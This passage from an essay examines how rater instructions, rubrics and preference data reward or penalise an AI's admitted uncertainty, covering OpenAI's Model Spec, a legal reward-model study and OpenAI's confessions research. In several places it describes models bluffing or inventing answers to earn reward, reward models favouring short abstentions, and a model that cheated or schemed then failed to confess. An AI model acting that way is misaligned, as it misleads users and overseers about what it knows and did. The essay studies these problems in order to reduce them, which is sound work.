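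The final instructions also distinguished honest doubt from evasion. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad reply, because she didn't go to jail and the model should correct the premise. Simply telling raters to reward humility doesn't show them this difference.

For borderline cases, however, the same instructions told raters to ask which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Nahar and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with abstentions than with wrong answers, so raters who took that question literally might stop putting truth first. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and rating interfaces affect the data and the resulting model. OpenAI later compared reward models trained on ordinary users' choices with ones trained on policy experts' choices. The results hint that guidance can matter,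 though the two groups saw different prompts.

### Grading by a ranking of outcomes

Ranking the types of answer gives raters less discretion to reward doubt for its own sake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version as organized around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of the five, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The update also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions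 and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The ranking above and the examples below are from the 2025 version.

That version grades sample replies as compliant, as having minor issues, or as violations. For a hard problem from a mathematics competition, the grades are:

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Correct solution | Compliant |
| Tries two approaches, admits that both failed and offers to continue | Minor issues |
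| Reaches a wrong answer but points out a doubtful assumption | Minor issues |
| Wrong solution stated confidently | Violation |
| "This question is too hard for me." | Violation |

"No answer" covers two different replies. Admitting failure after a real attempt is a minor fault, while giving up at once gets the same grade as a confident error. A hedged wrong answer that points out the doubtful assumption is only a minor issue here, but "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash for "gremlin" is a violation, though a less serious one than the same hash with no hedge. A rater who had only the five-step ranking would miss these differences.

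The examples also discourage needless doubt. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the reply marked as a violation says that the reasons are hard to know and that any answer would be speculation. The compliant reply gives the reported reasons and some possible ones, and adds that neither company has confirmed them. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when it would, or should, change what the user does, and to take more care when an error would be more serious.

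Two of the rules could make honest doubt harder to reward. By default, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary words and avoid percentages, although it may give ranges for quantities such as the number of extinct species. But Gaertig and Simmons's participants didn't mark down some kinds of doubt, including stated probabilities. Stated probabilities are also easier to check for calibration than phrases like "I think", which have no agreed value.

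Under the other rule, the model should leave out any inessential detail it's unsure of. This is often good writing, but raters can't tell whether a missing detail was left out because of doubt or never considered, so they have no admission of uncertainty to reward. A model that learned to drop doubtful details too freely would resemble an employee who keeps quiet.

In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic sets a similar aim without a ranking. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it's relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both documents describe how a model should behave, but neither shows that raters will apply the standard. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's document. Similar tests for raters would give them hedged and unhedged answers known to be right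 or wrong and count how often their choices followed the ranking.

Instructions that rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, don't settle how sure a model should be before it answers, even if raters follow them perfectly. That ranking is consistent with any positive penalty for errors. Suppose raters who can check answers follow the ranking but sometimes slip, choosing a right answer over an abstention 95% of the time and an abstention over a wrong answer 80% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gaps are 2.9 and 1.4, so a model that maximizes reward should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 32%.

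If the two percentages were swapped, the threshold would be 68%, even though the raters would have the same ranking in mind. The difference would come entirely from where they made mistakes. If they never made any, the best-fitting gaps would grow without limit, and their choices wouldn't determine a threshold. Developers who want a particular threshold therefore have to assign scores to the outcomes, such as +1, 0 and −3.

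### A fixed rule for legal questions

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, took the choice away from raters altogether. They were interested in systems that search legal documents and answer from the passages they find. They wanted a reward model that would prefer "The provided context is insufficient" whenever the passages didn't contain the answer. They built its training data as follows:

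1. They took 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, each with a passage that supports the answer.
2. For each question they made six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, with everything from the same part of the source book removed.
3. Four language models answered every question from every set, which produced 2,400 replies.
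4. An AI judge marked whether each reply attempted an answer, abstained or was unusable. It also marked whether each attempt was supported by the passages, legally correct and complete.
5. A rule then compared the replies in pairs. When the supporting passage was missing, an abstention beat any attempt. When it was present, an attempt beat an abstention, and the rule chose between two attempts by support first, then correctness, then completeness.

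The researchers applied the rule to 3,600 pairs and dropped the ties, which left 1,220 preference pairs. They used 940 for training, 124 for development and 156 for testing. No human rater chose between the replies, so the study can't show how people would treat these abstentions. The labels were fairly stable when the researchers rebuilt the pairs using other AI judges, with 91.7% of pairs keeping their direction and 1.2% reversing.

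Before training, most of the 14 general-purpose models Franzone and colleagues tried as scorers did little better than chance on a broader test of answers based on retrieved passages. Training on preference pairs helped, and on that test it most improved the models' preference for abstention when the passages were insufficient. On the legal test, the best combination of legal and general pairs raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points. Accuracy also rose by 16.2 points on a test of US housing law, although the legal training data came mainly from Victoria. With 156 test pairs, chance could move an accuracy of around 70% by about seven points either way, so the largest gain is convincing, but small differences between training recipes may be due to chance.

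Reply length nearly spoiled the measurement. A common way to score a reply with a language model is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). Each logarithm is negative, so longer replies tend to score lower. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens averaging −0.5 and an abstention has 12 tokens averaging −1.5. The abstention has the higher total (−18 versus −100) because it is short, but the answer has the higher average per token. Franzone and colleagues used the average on their legal test and added training pairs with more balanced lengths, which substantially improved the results. Without such a check, a scorer that merely favors short replies could seem to have learned when to abstain.

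The rule itself has a more serious flaw. When the supporting passage is present, it ranks any attempt above an abstention regardless of correctness, so a model that overlooked the passage would score higher by inventing an answer than by saying "I couldn't find this in the documents". No positive penalty for errors justifies ranking an incorrect attempt above an abstention. The labels already include correctness, so the rule could easily be changed to rank correct attempts above abstentions and incorrect ones below.

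When the passage is missing, the rule favors abstention even over an answer the model remembers correctly. This reverses part of OpenAI's 2025 ranking, but it makes sense in law, where an answer without a source may be useless. The approach depends on the researchers removing the passage themselves, so they know which questions the documents can't answer. It doesn't carry over easily to questions a model answers from memory, because nobody can remove a fact from the model in the same way and be sure it's gone.

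### Giving raters more to go on

When a question has a known answer, the simplest way to help raters is to show it to them, so they don't have to guess from tone whether a reply is right. But they still need to know what the model could have known. If they see the correct hash for "gremlin" beside "I'm not sure", they might even think worse of the reply, because the answer now looks easy.

Developers could show raters several of the model's other attempts at the same question. If the model gave the same hash for "hello" ten times and ten different hashes for "gremlin", a rater could see that "I'm not sure" was right for "gremlin" and unhelpful for "hello". This follows the remedy in Backus and Little's theory, in which the decision-maker learns whether the question was answerable. Showing other attempts would work less well for popular myths, which a model might repeat the same way every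 time. This is only a suggestion, and a useful test would measure whether seeing the extra attempts helps raters tell warranted abstentions from unhelpful ones.

A second way to help is to ask raters about facts separately. In Ouyang and colleagues' interface, contractors scored each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination, then ranked the replies. None of the listed questions asked whether a reply's doubt was justified. The reward model was trained only on the rankings, so a contractor could mark a reply as containing a hallucination and still rank it first, and the mark would have no effect on training.

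A developer could subtract points for each marked hallucination before computing the reward. But this penalizes only the errors that raters notice, and Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most errors. Asking raters separately about hallucinations is therefore most useful when they also have a reference answer or enough paid time to look things up.

Expert rubrics split the judgment into more parts. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and an AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets. One of the seven themes, responding under uncertainty, includes some conversations where more information could settle the uncertainty, some where nothing could, and some with no real uncertainty, so a model that always hedges shouldn't score well.

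An example from OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* shows what such criteria could look like. A user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what's wrong. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" violates the spec. A good reply says that dizziness has many possible causes, names this one as typical, and explains when to see a doctor. A physician could give points for the likely cause and the advice, and subtract points for a firm diagnosis. The grader would then have no reason to consider whether the reply sounded authoritative.

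Physicians write these criteria for a conversation, though, not for a particular model. They can specify that the patient's symptoms leave the diagnosis open, but they can't know whether a given model has learned a drug dose. Rubrics are therefore better suited to uncertainty in the evidence than to a model's own ignorance. They can also encourage too much hedging. If a criterion gives points for mentioning uncertainty, a model can earn them with a stock sentence, much as InstructGPT may have earned reward for hedging on a question about a pumpkin.

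Raters can also learn a standard through practice. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people would compare short clips from a simple delivery game in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do. One standard was the points earned in a clip, and another was regret, or how far the player's decisions fell short of the best available. Showing people these quantities, training them to use one of the standards, and rewording the question each had a significant effect on their choices.

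Raters judging abstentions need something close to the second standard, which is to judge a decision by the options available rather than by its outcome. A similar course could explain how right answers, errors and abstentions are scored, then let raters practice on questions with known answers. Players in Zhou and colleagues' experiment learned the value of accurate hedges within about 20 rounds of feedback. But neither experiment trained people to choose between written answers, and a delivery game has exact scores, which most conversations lack.

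### Letting raters say that they can't judge

Raters sometimes don't know which answer is better, and a form that offers only "A" or "B" forces them to pick one anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a real preference, because questions force answers people might not otherwise give and time pressure encourages snap judgments. In survey research they cite, adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers.

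The researchers searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same AI reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and at 15. The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in another 14.

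In one of those 14 cases, a model gave a noncommittal reply when asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 once and 54 another time. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. A single low score for a cautious answer may therefore be a poor guide to that rater's settled view. But the researchers chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions among them don't show how common such ratings are. In the wider set of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs.

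Inconsistent ratings didn't cancel out in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Wording mattered too, since 16.7% of ratings for prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test hedged answers, but their results are a reason to doubt that uncertain raters simply choose at random.

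Whether a "cannot judge" option would help depends on what uncertain raters do when forced to choose. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers that differ only by a hedge. They have a view on 40 pairs, choosing the plain answer in 24, and can't decide on the other 60.

| What raters do with the 60 undecided pairs | Plain answer chosen | Resulting gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 54 of 100 | 0.16 |
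| Go by tone, choosing the plain answer 70% of the time | 66 of 100 | 0.66 |
| Skip them | 24 of 40 | 0.41 |

Letting raters skip comparisons they can't judge would reduce the penalty for admitted uncertainty if they would otherwise choose by tone, but increase it if they would otherwise choose at random, because random choices dilute the bias of the other raters. The studies of financial advisers suggest that people rely on tone when they have nothing better, so the option would probably help. It wouldn't remove the preference for confident answers among raters who believe they can judge.

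Ouyang and colleagues' contractors already had some of this freedom. They could skip unclear tasks, and the researchers generally told them to skip those beyond their expertise. The researchers also encouraged them to rank replies as tied when they seemed similar in quality. Ties and skipped tasks were then left out of the reward model's training. This avoids false preferences, but the questions raters can't judge are often the ones on which a model should admit doubt. The reward model has to score replies to those questions by extending what it learned from easier ones. Sending skipped pairs to a specialist, or to someone with more time, would supply the missing comparisons but cost more.

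The contractors could also question their instructions in a shared chat room with the researchers, who revised any that were confusing or inconsistent. In an anonymous survey, all 19 respondents agreed that they had understood what to do. However, the researchers had selected contractors partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. This is a sensible way to find careful people, but as in Prendergast's theory of yes-men, it gives applicants a reason to guess what the researchers think. If developers keep scoring raters this way after hiring them, an honest "I can't tell" may look like poor work.

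Raters who choose "cannot judge" must therefore not lose pay or later assignments. But if they are paid as much for skipping as for judging, some will skip any pair that looks difficult. Developers could mix in pairs of answers whose quality they already know, some with a clear winner and some with two equally good answers. A careful rater would pick a winner in the first kind and skip the second or call it a tie. This again resembles Backus and Little's remedy, applied to the raters instead of the model.

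Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items, rewording others and changing the order of the answers, then giving less weight to ratings that fail these checks. They leave open whether this would improve reward models. The checks would miss a rater who penalizes every hedge, because that rater is consistent. To catch that bias, developers would need to show raters the same pair of answers twice, with the hedge first on the right answer and then on the wrong one. A good rater would prefer the right answer both times.

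### Correcting the choices afterward

Developers can also correct preference data they already have, without collecting new ratings. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users voted against refusals of harmful requests, so they reversed the labels on such pairs to make the refusal the chosen answer. They report that a reward model trained on the corrected data showed a 37% gain on safety tests, with no loss in general performance. But the experiment corrected a preference about policy refusals, so it doesn't show whether the same method would work for answers that admit uncertainty.

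Offsetting raters' dislike of doubt could take only a few changed results, but choosing which to change is hard. If plain answers beat hedged ones in 55 of 100 pairs, reversing five of those 55 results makes the score even. Reversing five at random would reward hedging regardless of correctness, and the reward model would learn that hedging is harmless everywhere. Reversing only pairs in which the hedged answer was right and the plain one wrong would correct real mistakes, but someone would have to check the answers, which the original raters didn't do.

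The obvious candidates for correction are pairs in which raters chose an invented answer over an honest "I don't know". A developer would also have to keep the pairs in which a right answer beat a needless abstention, or the reward model might learn to favor abstaining in general. Editing the reward model itself, such as by removing the direction that represents hedging, avoids the search for individual mistakes but can't add information about which answers were right.

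### Rewarding a separate admission

All of these designs use one rating to cover both how useful an answer is and how honestly it expresses doubt. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried separating the two. They trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its normal answer with a report, called a confession, that lists what the model was supposed to do, whether it complied, and where it was unsure or fell short. An AI judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

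The model therefore loses no reward by admitting a fault in a confession. If it invents a citation and the raters miss it, admitting this in the answer would probably lower the reward under ordinary training. Admitting it in a confession earns reward, and the answer keeps whatever it had earned. The researchers assume that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn a high honesty score, which seems more plausible when a fault is obvious than when the judge would struggle to detect it.

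The researchers tested the method on situations designed to bring out invented facts, ignored instructions, cheating on tasks and scheming. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure counts all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it isn't the share of faults that went unreported. The model often confessed before any special training, and the training improved its honesty only modestly.

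The method clearly resembles the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also separates a report from the penalty for what it describes. But a pilot's report protects the pilot from a penalty the FAA might otherwise impose, while a model's confession doesn't change the reward for its answer. NASA removes names before sharing reports, whereas a confession is useful to a user only if it stays attached to the answer. Pilots can also choose not to report. The model has to write a confession every time, though it can still falsely claim that it complied.

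The model still has an incentive to bluff if confessing doesn't change the answer's reward. In the earlier example, raters who caught 30% of errors gave guesses an average of 0.28 points and abstentions 0. If an honest confession earns 1 point in either case, guessing and then confessing earns an average of 1.28, while abstaining earns 1. Users would benefit only if they saw the confession, or if the developer used it to flag the answer or substitute a better one.

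Developers would also be tempted to use confessions in later training, for instance by marking down every answer whose confession admitted a guess. That would penalize candor again, and the model would get a higher reward by guessing and denying it. Pilots would likewise have less reason to report their mistakes if the FAA began using the reports against them.

A model can confess only what it has some internal sign of, and no reward can change that. If it learned a false date and treats it as true, it will honestly report that the date is right. Confessions are better suited to guesses that the model could recognize as guesses. Moon's results suggest that these are common, since models seemed to keep most of their information about which answers were doubtful. But in the confession experiments, an AI judge graded reports about finished answers, so the results don't show whether human raters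 would reward the same admission in the answer itself.
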